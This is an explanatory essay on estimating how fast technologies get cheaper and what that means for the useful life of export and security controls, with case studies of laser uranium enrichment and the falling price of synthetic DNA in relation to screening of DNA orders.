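Setting a ten-year sunset clause or a yearly review of a limit means guessing how fast a product will get cheaper. The formula for useful life expresses that guess as g, and the examples so far have assumed a value for it. In practice, officials have to estimate g from past prices, often with only a few years of data. Researchers have tested such estimates on the price histories of dozens of products by forecasting prices for years when the actual prices were already known.

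### Two laws that usually agree

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year. The useful-life formula already uses this curve, C(t) = C₀ × e^(−gt), in which cost depends only on time.

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, published a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production Z, the total number of units made so far:

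C = C₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−w).

Z₀ is the cumulative production when the cost was C₀, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of cumulative production Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.32 gives the 20% fall per doubling that early aircraft studies found.

Devendra Sahal, who studied how technologies improve, pointed out in 1979 that the two laws often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows at a steady yearly rate r, then Z = Z₀ × e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes

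C(t) = C₀ × e^(−wrt),

which is Moore's law with g = w × r.

For solar modules, for example, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated a w of 0.38 and a cumulative production growth rate of 0.318, which together give a g of 0.121. The average yearly fall in the modules' price, measured without any production data, was also 0.121.

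The match is common because production of successful products tends to grow exponentially, and adding up past production smooths out the fluctuations. By an approximation in the same paper, if production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of production itself. Cumulative production then grows at a nearly steady rate, so its effect on cost cannot be separated from the effect of time using price data.

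### Why the choice matters for controls

Under Moore's law, a control does not affect g, the rate at which costs fall. That rate stays the same however many customers the control removes, and it is the same in a country cut off from the world market as elsewhere.

Under Wright's law, a control that shrinks the market slows the decline in cost. Suppose it permanently removes a fifth of a product's sales, and the remaining sales keep growing at the old rate of r = 0.3. Cumulative production eventually settles a fifth below its level without the control, a gap equal to about nine months' growth. Prices therefore reach each later level up to nine months late, whatever the value of w. A control changes the rate of decline, g, in the long run only if it slows the market's growth. If r falls from 0.3 to 0.2, g falls by a third and the control's useful life increases by half. Buyers in the exporting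 country also wait longer for lower prices.

A target that can no longer import must also gain its own production experience. If w is one third and the target's factories have made 1% as many units as the world's leading producers, the target's unit cost is about 4.6 times the leaders'. If the target then doubles its cumulative production every year while the leaders' grows at r = 0.3, it takes almost twelve years to catch up.

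A producer that has made very little can double its cumulative output fastest, so under Wright's law a protected home market can speed up the fall in a target's costs. By leading to such a market, a control could raise the target's rate of decline from g to h, as critics of the chip controls fear. Beijing's decision to reserve part of its market for Chinese chipmakers makes sense under Wright's law, but it would not lower their costs any faster under Moore's law, which ties costs to time rather than output.

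These calculations assume that producers learn only from their own output. The evidence on this is mixed. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) cites one study in which makers of memory chips gained a good deal from the experience of firms in other countries, and another that found only mild gains between American shipyards. If producers also learn from foreign firms, a target that has produced little is not as far behind as its own output suggests.

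It is also unclear whether either law holds in the countries that controls often target. *Technological knowledge progress* tested both on 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017 and found mixed evidence. Technological knowledge grew with time, as under Moore's law, but slow learning lengthened the doubling time under Wright's law by 18 years. The study measured production by income per person, which is much less direct than counting the units a factory has made.

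### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared how well six laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data up to a past year and checking its forecast against the costs that followed.

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a law in which cost depends on annual production, and two combined laws. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A law combining Moore's and Wright's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped, which shows how hard it is to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

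The forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead, and they differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A forecast's accuracy therefore depends less on the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law than on how erratic the product's costs are.

Lafond and Bailey's team repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a different statistical model. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even though the test supplied it with the true future production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict those too, so for a product whose market keeps growing as before, Moore's law is simpler and about as accurate.

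A control may be intended to slow a market's growth, and the hindcasts provide little evidence about that case. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production seldom fell much in their data, and that distinguishing Moore's law from Wright's law would require enough examples in which production did not grow exponentially.

Moore's law and Wright's law can perform about equally well on one set of data and give different forecasts on another. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) fitted both laws to the working lives of craft sent to explore other bodies in the solar system, and the errors were almost identical. When the paper did the same for satellites, the two laws gave clearly different forecasts. The number of satellites reaching the end of their lives each year had risen rapidly and then levelled off.

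### What wartime factories show

Even a close fit to Wright's law doesn't show that production lowers costs, because lower costs also raise production. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to production. Demand would grow 5% a year at a constant price, and every 1% fall in price adds 1.5% to sales. Production then grows about 20% a year, and an analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find a w of 0.5, or a 29% fall in cost per doubling, even though none of the decline comes from experience.

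Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War because price did not drive demand there. The army ordered what the fighting required, and output rose steeply and then dropped, so experience did not grow in step with time. For example, Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and production peaked at 400 a month that September. It had collapsed by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

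They assembled three sets of data and estimated how much of the fall in cost came with time alone.

| Data | What it measures | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour per unit | 33% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost, early and late in the war | 60% |
| Contract prices for branches of the War Department | Price index | 54% |

They attribute the rest to experience. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that both contributed about equally.

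The split is approximate. The researchers had to estimate how many units manufacturers had built before the war, and other plausible estimates raise the share due to time to as much as about 70%. In the contract price data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The researchers also had no monthly figures on research spending for each product, so some of what they credit to experience may have come from research. Results also varied widely by product, and the prices of clothing and other common supplies rose during the war.

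Even an approximate split between experience and time helps in judging a control. If a cost is a thousand times the budget and falls at g = 0.3 a year, a control that halves the growth of cumulative production lasts 23 years under Moore's law, the same as if production growth had not slowed, and 46 years under Wright's law. If half of the decline comes from experience and half from time, g falls to 0.225 and the control lasts about 31 years. The extra eight or so years are a considerable gain, but few controls halve the growth of a world market.

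### From a forecast to a range of dates

A forecast of useful life needs a margin of error as well as a date. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a margin of error for cost forecasts and tested it on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm falls by μ, the long-run average of g, plus or minus a random shock whose typical size is K, the volatility. The shocks accumulate, so a year in which cost falls less than average raises the expected cost in every later year.

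The variance of a forecast made τ years ahead, from m past yearly changes, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimated trend and grows faster. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, but the second is four times as large 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of prices. The squared errors were about twice what the formula gives, because unusually fast or slow declines tend to persist from one year to the next. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well across the whole range. Forecasts improved with more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly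 than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost on a given date. For a control the calculation runs the other way, to the date on which the cost first falls to a given level. Let a = ln(C₀/B), the logarithm of the gap between the cost and the target's budget. For a random walk with drift μ and volatility K, the time until the cost first falls by a has

mean a/μ and variance aK²/μ³.

The mean is a/μ years, as in the basic formula. By then, accumulated shocks have typically moved the logarithm of cost K × √(a/μ) away from its trend. The trend falls by μ a year, so dividing that distance by μ converts it into years, and squaring the result gives the variance, aK²/μ³.

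If the cost must fall a thousandfold before the control expires, a, the natural logarithm of that gap, is 6.9. If the logarithm of the cost falls by an average of 0.3 a year (μ), with a standard deviation of 0.2 (K), the control lasts 23 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 years. There is a 90% chance that it expires between 18 and 29 years after the government sets it. The cost itself is much harder to forecast. After 23 years it is typically above or below its trend by a factor of about 2.6, but at the average rate of decline the cost falls by that factor in just over three years.

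The next table applies the same thousandfold gap to the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for real products.

| Product | μ | K | Mean life (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 15 | 3.3 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 69 | 12 |
| PVC plastic | 0.07 | 0.06 | 99 | 9 |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 345 | 74 |

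Transistors and memory chips got cheaper at similar speeds, but memory prices were more erratic, which nearly doubles the spread of the forecast for memory. Across all 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more volatile. For aluminium the exact figures hardly matter, because the forecast runs to centuries, longer than governments plan for. Something other than price will decide how long a control lasts on a technology that gets cheaper this slowly.

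### When nobody knows the trend

The 18-to-29-year range assumes that officials know μ exactly, but they have to estimate it. An estimate from m yearly changes has a typical error of K/√m, which is 0.05 when K is 0.2 and m is 16. If the estimate is 0.3, the true drift could easily be 0.25, which gives a mean life of about 28 years, or 0.35, which gives about 20.

The table below gives 90% ranges for the same control, combining the error in μ with the later shocks. The right-hand column also allows for the persistence of shocks that Farmer and Lafond found.

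| How officials know μ | If shocks are independent | If shocks persist |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 18 to 29 years | 17 to 31 years |
| From 16 yearly changes | 17 to 34 years | 15 to 41 years |
| From 5 yearly changes | 15 to 48 years | 13 to 69 years |

The central estimate is 23 years in every case. The ranges assume that K is known, but officials would have to estimate it too, which would widen the ranges further.

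Poor data moves the late end of the range much further than the early end. In this example, the early date moves only from 18 years to 13 between the best case and the worst. If costs fall slightly faster than expected, the control expires a few years earlier, but if they fall slightly more slowly, it can last decades longer. A government that wants to avoid relying on a control that no longer works should therefore plan around the early date.

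If the trend is well known, a wider gap reduces the forecast's percentage error, because the shocks average out over a longer period. With the same μ and K, the standard deviation is 24% of the mean life for a tenfold gap (1.8 years on a mean of 7.7) and 14% for a thousandfold gap. But an error in μ doesn't average out, and it distorts a long forecast by the same percentage as a short one.

### Technologies missing from the data

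All of this evidence comes from technologies that were sold for years. Nagy and colleagues included a product only if they had at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data. That rules out products abandoned after five years and products that never reached the market, such as several laser enrichment projects. Lafond and Bailey's team took most of their data from published experience curves, and they warn that the sample is probably strongly biased.

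Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 of 66 technologies because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. The estimated cost of nuclear electricity had risen by 0.13 a year. Dropping these technologies suits a study of how improving technologies improve, but an official setting a control doesn't know in advance whether the technology will be one of them.

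If a controlled technology has the same one-in-five chance of not getting cheaper as the original 66, the probability that the control in the example has expired after 23 years falls from about a half to about 40%, and there is a 20% chance that falling costs never end it. An untried technology probably has a higher chance of not getting cheaper, because all 66 had already lasted long enough to leave a price record.

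Expert judgement does not clearly make forecasts more reliable. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's *Technology Review* and judged these choices to be poor forecasts. It suggests instead watching technologies that are already improving quickly, such as electronic components. This should give better forecasts, but it cannot identify a new technique that has no track record yet.

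A forecast that leaves out new techniques can also make a control look safer than it is. A price series for one way of making something doesn't include the method that replaces it. For example, the centrifuge could not have been predicted from the costs of diffusion plants.

Costs can start to rise after decades of decline. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of American coal power back to 1882. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. In 1970, a forecast that extended this decline of almost seventy years would have wrongly predicted that costs would keep falling.

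The price of coal showed no long-term trend over more than a century, which limits how far the cost of coal-fired electricity can fall. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of that cost, so even if plants cost nothing to build and run, the electricity would be only 2.5 times cheaper. Extrapolating the fall in plant costs alone would give an expiry date for a control even if the buyer could never afford the fuel.

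## Do predicted cost collapses arrive? Laser enrichment of uranium

Price histories exist only for products that somebody has sold, so they can't show how often techniques become cheap when experts expect them to. Laser enrichment of uranium is a well-documented example of a technique that experts expected to become cheap. Since the 1970s, American scientists and officials have forecast that lasers would make enrichment much cheaper and the plants small enough to hide. By December 2026 nobody had built a commercial laser plant, though one company had just received a licence for a plant in Kentucky.

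### Why lasers looked cheap

The two main isotopes of uranium are chemically identical and differ only slightly in mass. Diffusion plants and centrifuges both exploit that small difference, so each machine achieves little separation and a plant needs a great many of them. But the isotopes also absorb slightly different colours of light. A laser tuned to uranium-235 affects only those atoms, so its energy goes into less than 1% of the material. If one or a few passes are enough, the plant can be small and use little power.

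In the early 1970s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began laser enrichment experiments with uranium vapour, while Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, worked with a uranium gas. Avco-Everett, a private research company, formed a joint venture with Exxon to build an enrichment business. Avco-Everett's founder, Arthur Kantrowitz, worried at first that laser enrichment looked like "a garage operation" that could spread nuclear weapons, according to a history from Optica, the optics society.

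### The warnings of the 1970s

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment asked the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran American nuclear research, how long secrecy and export controls could delay the spread of laser enrichment. The public version of ERDA's *Uranium Laser Isotope Separation and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, which omits 11½ pages of secret material, gives no estimate in years.

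ERDA expected commercial use to take at least ten years, plus the time needed to build a full-scale plant, but it thought a small weapons program might use lasers sooner. A plant for such a program would need little space or electricity, so it could probably run undetected. ERDA did not think the technique would spread weapons by itself, because many countries could already build them and had chosen not to. It rated the near-term abilities of terrorist groups as extremely low. The physicist Allan Krass examined the link between laser enrichment and nuclear weapons in *Science* the same year.

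ERDA called secrecy "only transitory protection", but expected it to slow the technique's spread if every industrial country with a program took part. Its model was the centrifuge, which the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had informally agreed to keep secret since 1960. ERDA judged that this had protected American designs very well, but by then A. Q. Khan had copied Urenco's designs in the Netherlands.

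ERDA could not yet say which equipment and know-how export controls should cover, because the process was still in the laboratory. Any control on a technology that exists mainly as a forecast has this weakness, because officials cannot list the critical parts of an unfinished design.

Some developers claimed that their laser enrichment processes were proliferation resistant. Physics Today's *Laser enrichment process called proliferation resistant* (1979) reported one such claim, and noted that outsiders had trouble getting details because governments classified much of the work and companies kept other parts confidential.

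### What lasers were supposed to cost

The most optimistic forecast came from *Economic Perspective for Uranium Enrichment*, an article in Los Alamos's magazine in the early 1980s. It put the cost of laser enrichment at about $30 per SWU when customers were paying $110. In 1985 David Bodde of the Congressional Budget Office gave Congress the Department of Energy's estimates for Livermore's process. The table compares the forecasts with prices at the time.

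| Date | Forecast cost of laser enrichment, per SWU | What buyers paid, per SWU |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s (Los Alamos) | about $30 | $110 |
| 1985 (Department of Energy) | $39 | about $90 from Urenco, which used centrifuges, and $135 from the United States |
| 2000 (Livermore) | below $60, for re-enriching waste | $80 to $85 |

The forecasts cover different processes, but the promised saving shrank as the engineering advanced, from almost three-quarters of the price to perhaps a quarter.

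Comparing a cost with a price also overstates the laser's advantage, because prices include the repayment of old investments. According to Bodde (1985), the Department of Energy expected an advanced centrifuge plant to cost $47 per SWU, on the same basis as its $39 for lasers, which made lasers only 17% cheaper. Expected running costs were almost identical, at $25.80 for lasers and $26.10 for centrifuges, so nearly all the advantage came from lower expected development and construction costs. The Los Alamos forecast also depended on construction costs, which it assumed would be $1 billion for a laser plant and about $6 billion for a centrifuge plant of the same capacity. Nobody had built a laser plant, so its construction cost was the most important figure and also the hardest to check.

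The laser process saved energy compared with diffusion, but not compared with modern centrifuges. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that its process needed 5% of the electricity that American diffusion plants used, or about 120 kilowatt-hours per SWU. That is more than twice what a modern centrifuge plant needs.

### The American program, 1980 to 1999

The forecasts shaped policy long before anyone could test them. In a 1980 study, the Department of Energy concluded that the cheapest plan was to cancel the centrifuge plant being built in Ohio and replace the old diffusion plants with a more advanced process in the mid-1990s. GAO reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. The department noted that both analyses assumed the new technology would work.

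In the early 1980s the department chose Livermore's process over two rivals, including the Los Alamos process with the $30 forecast. It planned to compare lasers with the best centrifuge around 1990, according to *Laser separation of uranium chosen for scaleup*. Instead it chose lasers in 1985 and gave up the centrifuge plant, on which the government had already spent $2.3 billion. The laser plant was to start production in 1995 and reach full output by 1999.

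In April 1991 the department still lacked convincing cost projections, and GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1991) urged it to produce them before building anything. That August GAO reported that independent experts expected the demonstration to succeed, but that it would not supply the cost data needed for a decision by the end of 1992.

Congress then transferred the project to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which ran the diffusion plants and became a private company in 1998. Livermore finished a pilot plant in 1997 and ran it for more than a year and a half. One test met the target for continuous running, but the next three fell well short because of unexpected corrosion, which the team traced to an impurity. Several tests reached 80% of the target for enrichment efficiency. By March 1999 the results supported a cost estimate about equal to the cost of American diffusion, the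 technology that lasers were supposed to replace.

The same month, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 1999) published a draft plan for reviewing USEC's expected licence application. USEC dropped the project in June. USEC (1999) said that the remaining technical problems would take at least another year to fix and would push the cost of a plant above the earlier estimate of $2.5 billion, and that the return would be too low for the risk. Livermore blamed falling prices, rising costs at USEC's diffusion plants and the company's need to keep paying dividends. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a company with money to spare and a rising price might have paid for the extra year.

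By then Livermore's program had cost about $2 billion. The United States ended up with neither a laser plant nor a new centrifuge plant, and its last diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, ran until 2013. France and Japan also had laser programs, but neither produced a commercial plant.

### SILEX and the Paducah licence

When USEC gave up on the Livermore process, it already held exclusive rights to explore SILEX, a process that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999) reported that people expected SILEX to be simpler and cheaper. SILEX later passed to Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), then controlled by GE Hitachi. NRC records show that GLE received a licence for a plant in North Carolina in September 2012. It never built the plant, and the licence ended in January 2021. That year, Silex and the Canadian uranium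 company Cameco bought out GE Hitachi, and they now jointly own GLE.

Well before the buyout, GLE had turned to Paducah, where the government stores depleted uranium left over from the diffusion plant. WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment's Paducah site* (2026) reports that GLE was negotiating with the Department of Energy in 2014 and signed a deal in 2016 to re-enrich 200,000 tonnes of this uranium. On November 30, 2026, the NRC licensed GLE to build and operate a plant there, after a 16-month review that finished two months early. The licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) puts that at 47% of what American reactor operators bought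 in 2025.

GLE has completed a large-scale demonstration in North Carolina and reached Technology Readiness Level 6, which requires showing that a prototype works in realistic conditions. It is now working on level 7. Its licence shows that the planned facility meets the rules on safety, security and safeguards, but not that the plant will make money. GLE has yet to make a final decision to invest.

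WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) puts the plant's cost at $1.76 billion and gives 2030 as the target for first production. If that sum pays for all the licensed capacity, each SWU of yearly capacity costs about $290 to build. The 1985 estimate for Livermore's process was about $235 in 1986 dollars. American prices have roughly tripled since, so GLE is still predicting a cost collapse, to less than half the earlier estimate in real terms, but with a different process.

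Most federal money has gone to GLE's competitors. In January 2026 the Department of Energy gave GLE $28 million and three competitors $900 million each, according to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE's Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026), a repost of financial commentary. At least two of the three, Centrus and Orano, plan to use centrifuges. Silex's shares lost a third of their value in one trading session. But Kentucky and the county have offered GLE incentives worth nearly $100 million, and Cameco has agreed to buy everything the plant produces.

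### Would a licence spread the technique?

The North Carolina plant set off the main public dispute. UC Irvine's *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky* describes a 2010 Nature article in which the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen opposed the licence. They estimated that cheaper enrichment would save an average household at most about $2 a month on electricity, which they thought too little to justify the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. The NRC had not considered that risk in earlier licensing decisions, but Cohen argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave it authority to do so. The NRC's chairman invited both to meet him.

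The American Physical Society petitioned the NRC later that year to require a proliferation assessment from each applicant. The NRC granted the North Carolina licence without one and later rejected the petition, holding that its existing rules already dealt with the risk.

According to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, opponents argue that an American plant would renew foreign interest in laser enrichment and that a secret laser plant would be harder to find than a centrifuge plant.

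The first claim depends on what foreign governments would learn from an American plant. The physical principle has been public since the 1970s, and countries such as France and Japan ran programs without waiting for an American licence. Nobody has yet shown that laser enrichment is profitable, and secrecy rules could not hide that a plant had run at a profit for years. The 2012 licence did not test this claim because no plant was built. Refusing a licence would have kept other countries from learning whether laser enrichment is profitable only if none of them built a plant first, and ERDA had already warned in 1977 that American secrecy alone would do less than a common policy.

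The second claim was stronger in 1977 than it is now. A laser plant would have been almost invisible compared with a diffusion plant. But centrifuge plants are already hard to find, as North Korea's was, so a smaller laser plant would be less of an added problem for inspectors.

Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, noted that earlier laser methods had met with limited success. He then modelled a newer type of process and published the model in an academic journal, which suggests that secrecy protects the engineering more than the physics. ERDA had likewise kept design details secret because the principles were already in print.

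### Why it stalled

Engineering problems account for some of the delay. Corrosion and low efficiency kept Livermore's pilot plant from demonstrating its costs, and decades later GLE is still scaling up its own process. But USEC expected Livermore's remaining problems to take at least another year to solve, which does not explain a delay of several decades.

The enrichment market explains more. In 1985 the world could produce 42 million SWU a year, but it had used fewer than 18 million in 1983. Sellers also held almost 29 million SWU in stock, which they offered below the cost of production. Governments had built plants for a nuclear boom that never came. Existing plants could cut their prices almost to their running costs, while a new plant's prices also had to cover the cost of building it.

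The Los Alamos figures imply that a plant must earn about 16% of its construction cost each year. On that assumption, GLE's plant would need about $48 per SWU to cover construction alone. The spot price was below $40 in 2018 and about $190 at the end of 2024, so the same plant could have failed to cover its construction cost in 2018 and looked attractive in 2024, with no change in the technology. GLE got its first licence while prices were falling after the Fukushima accident, and its second after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed them up. Another glut is possible. Freedom Bunker cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that American capacity could reach 132% of the country's needs from 2032 if GLE and its competitors all build.

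Centrifuges had already delivered most of the saving that lasers promised over diffusion, so lasers offered only a further 17%. That was a weak reason to risk billions on an untried process when a proven one was for sale.

Secrecy probably mattered least in the United States, where Livermore had $2 billion and access to its own secrets and still could not persuade USEC to continue. Secrecy may have slowed smaller countries more, but nobody can separate its effect there from the effect of having no commercial reason to persist.

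### What a forecast does to a control

A predicted cost collapse shortens a control's useful life only if it arrives before the control would have expired anyway. If the gap is a thousandfold and costs fall at a rate of 0.3 a year, a control lasts 23 years. A new technique that immediately cuts the cost tenfold is equivalent to 7.7 years of ordinary decline. If it arrives in the first 15 years, the control expires after about 15 years. If it arrives between years 15 and 23, the control expires immediately. After year 23, its arrival makes no difference.

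Laser enrichment is now due in 2030 at the earliest, 53 years after ERDA's warning. If Kemp is right that the barrier to basic centrifuges had disappeared by the end of the 1980s, lasers would have come too late to matter much for most states, even if they had arrived roughly on ERDA's original schedule.

If officials in 1977 had treated the forecast as a firm date, they might have concluded that controls on centrifuges had about ten years left and were hardly worth enforcing. The government made a similar mistake with its own industry when it abandoned the centrifuge plant in 1985. Missed forecasts also create the opposite risk, because people who have heard the same warning for decades may ignore it when the technique finally works.

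A forecast can also keep a control in place indefinitely. Secrecy about laser enrichment has outlasted every predicted date for the technology's arrival. Defenders of the secrecy can credit it with the absence of secret laser plants, and critics can reply that nobody wanted such a plant while centrifuges were available. Neither side can prove its case. The argument continues partly because the secrecy costs little, as there is no export trade to lose. Computer makers, by contrast, had customers waiting and pressed the government to raise its export limits.

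Officials can't review such a control by watching prices, because there are none, but they can watch which companies risk their money. According to the National Academies, Exxon withdrew in 1981, while official studies were still predicting large savings. USEC left the Livermore process in 1999, and GE Hitachi sold its share of GLE without building the plant it had a licence for. Each company stood to lose money if the forecast was wrong, and their decisions were a better guide than the published estimates. GLE's decision to invest, when it comes, will therefore be better evidence of savings than its licence.

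## Does cheaper DNA weaken the screening of DNA orders?

Officials have never had a price to follow for laser enrichment, but they have had one for synthetic DNA for more than twenty years, and it has fallen a long way. The control on synthetic DNA is unusual because it doesn't rely on DNA being expensive. Many companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer before shipping. Cheaper DNA can weaken those checks only indirectly, by making them harder to pay for or by changing who makes the DNA.

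### What a provider checks

DNA carries genetic instructions as a sequence of four chemical units called bases. In gene synthesis, a customer sends a company a sequence as a text file, and the company makes short strands of DNA, called oligos, and joins them into a gene with that sequence. Researchers use these genes to develop vaccines and drugs, among other things. A finished gene has two matching strands, so sellers usually quote a price per base pair.

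Screening is meant to stop people from ordering parts of dangerous pathogens. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a two-part check in which software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the provider looks into whether the customer is suspicious. The provider then fills, delays or refuses the order.

Companies began screening DNA orders without any law requiring it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. By the mid-2000s private firms had written screening software for providers to use voluntarily. Several providers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen every gene order. Members don't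 all use the same databases or thresholds, according to *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, a guide from the Brussels think tank CFG.

The newest US policy and the proposed European law both cover DNA sequences of 50 bases or more, whatever their price. A gene of 1,500 base pairs cost about $6,000 in 2003 and costs $105 to $225 at prices advertised in 2026, which most laboratories and many individuals can afford. A control that relied on high prices would therefore have stopped working for single genes some years ago.

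### Carlson's curves

The usual source for DNA prices is Robert Carlson, who began collecting them in 2000 as a research fellow in Berkeley. His first graphs, published in 2003, showed the price per base of reading DNA (sequencing) and writing it (synthesis). They also compared the number of bases one person could read or write in a day with the number of transistors on a chip. Journalists and futurists came to call the graphs Carlson curves, a name he resisted for years because they are "just data rather than a law of the universe".

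Carlson had little data. He phoned laboratories for rough estimates and searched technical notes for instrument performance. The physicist Freeman Dyson looked at the early figures and doubted that they showed an exponential trend.

The price of reading DNA soon fell much faster than the price of writing it. Between 2003 and 2014 the price of sequencing fell from 5 cents a base to less than 0.0002 cents, a factor of about 31,000. The price of a synthetic gene fell from $4 a base to 15 cents, a factor of 27. In the useful-life formula, g was about 0.94 for reading and 0.30 for writing.

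Carlson attributes the slower curve mostly to demand. Every new phone needs more transistors than the last, so chipmakers sell more of them as they get cheaper. A drug manufacturer needs only one correct copy of a gene, because the organism that carries it then makes the rest. His post *On DNA and Transistors* cites a market survey that put the world market for synthetic genes at only $137 million in 2014. If costs fall as production grows, as under Wright's law, a market this small gives providers little experience to learn from.

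Technology also kept the price of DNA synthesis up. Carlson (2014), in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, observed that providers still used the same chemistry they had used for decades, and that labour, rent and equipment cost more than the materials. He thought oligos were unlikely to get much cheaper until somebody replaced the labour or the chemistry. Sequencing prices had also flattened by then, because Illumina made most of the machines and, without much competition, had no reason to cut its prices.

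In the same post, Carlson relabelled his vertical axis from "cost", which is what a provider spends to make the DNA, to "price", which is what the customer pays. The distinction hardly mattered when either could change tenfold in a year, but it matters now that change is slower. Carlson found that providers had often sold DNA for less than it cost them, and that many of these companies went bankrupt. A low price can therefore be misleading, much as the SWU price was, because it may mean that a company is about to fail. Carlson expects prices to rise from time to time.

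### How fast are gene prices falling now?

GenScript, a large gene-synthesis company, put the 2014 price of genes at $0.34 per base pair in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* lists the prices four sellers advertised in August 2026: $0.07 at Twist Bioscience, $0.08 at Quintara, and $0.15 at both Bio Basic and GenScript. The drop from $0.34 to this range gives g of about 0.07 to 0.13, meaning prices fell roughly 7 to 12% a year. The table compares this with the earlier rates in Carlson's data.

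| Period | Price per base or base pair | g | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2009 | $4.00 to $0.39 | 0.39 | 6 years |
| 2009 to 2014 | $0.39 to $0.15 | 0.19 | 12 years |
| 2014 to 2026 | $0.34 to between $0.07 and $0.15 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 17 to 34 years |

The last row probably overstates the recent fall in price because it compares two different kinds of price. GenScript's 2014 figure appears to be an average over everything it sold, including difficult orders. An advertised price is the lowest a seller offers, for a sequence of ordinary length with no awkward structure and standard delivery. BioBricks notes that sellers charge more for complex sequences and faster delivery, and often bill separately for inserting the gene into a usable carrier. GenScript's customers in 2026 therefore pay more on average than the advertised $0.15.

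The starting price of $0.34 is also in doubt. Carlson thought it was much too high and suspected that GenScript had counted both strands, which would make it $0.17 a base. His own figure for 2014 is $0.15. If buyers in 2014 paid about $0.17 for what sellers now advertise at $0.07 to $0.15, the price has fallen only 1 to 7% a year.

The later figures in Carlson's table are 3 cents a base for genes in 2016 and 2 cents in 2017. The 2017 figure is less than a third of the cheapest advertised price in 2026. Prices may have risen since, or the two figures may come from bulk deals that ordinary customers couldn't get. Carlson warns that very different prices exist at the same time. He estimated in his post on the GenScript prospectus that gene prices were falling about 5% a year, close to the slow end of the range for 2014 to 2026.

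Gene prices have fallen slowly so far, but they could start to fall faster. Providers now build many genes from oligos that they make in tiny volumes on chip-like arrays. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) reports claimed prices for array oligos of between $0.00001 and $0.001 a base. The hundredfold range shows how little outsiders know about these prices, but even the highest is far below the per-base price of a finished gene. Most of the remaining expense is therefore in joining, checking and delivering the DNA. A company that automated those steps could break the trend, much as the centrifuge did for uranium enrichment.

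### How a lower price could weaken the checks

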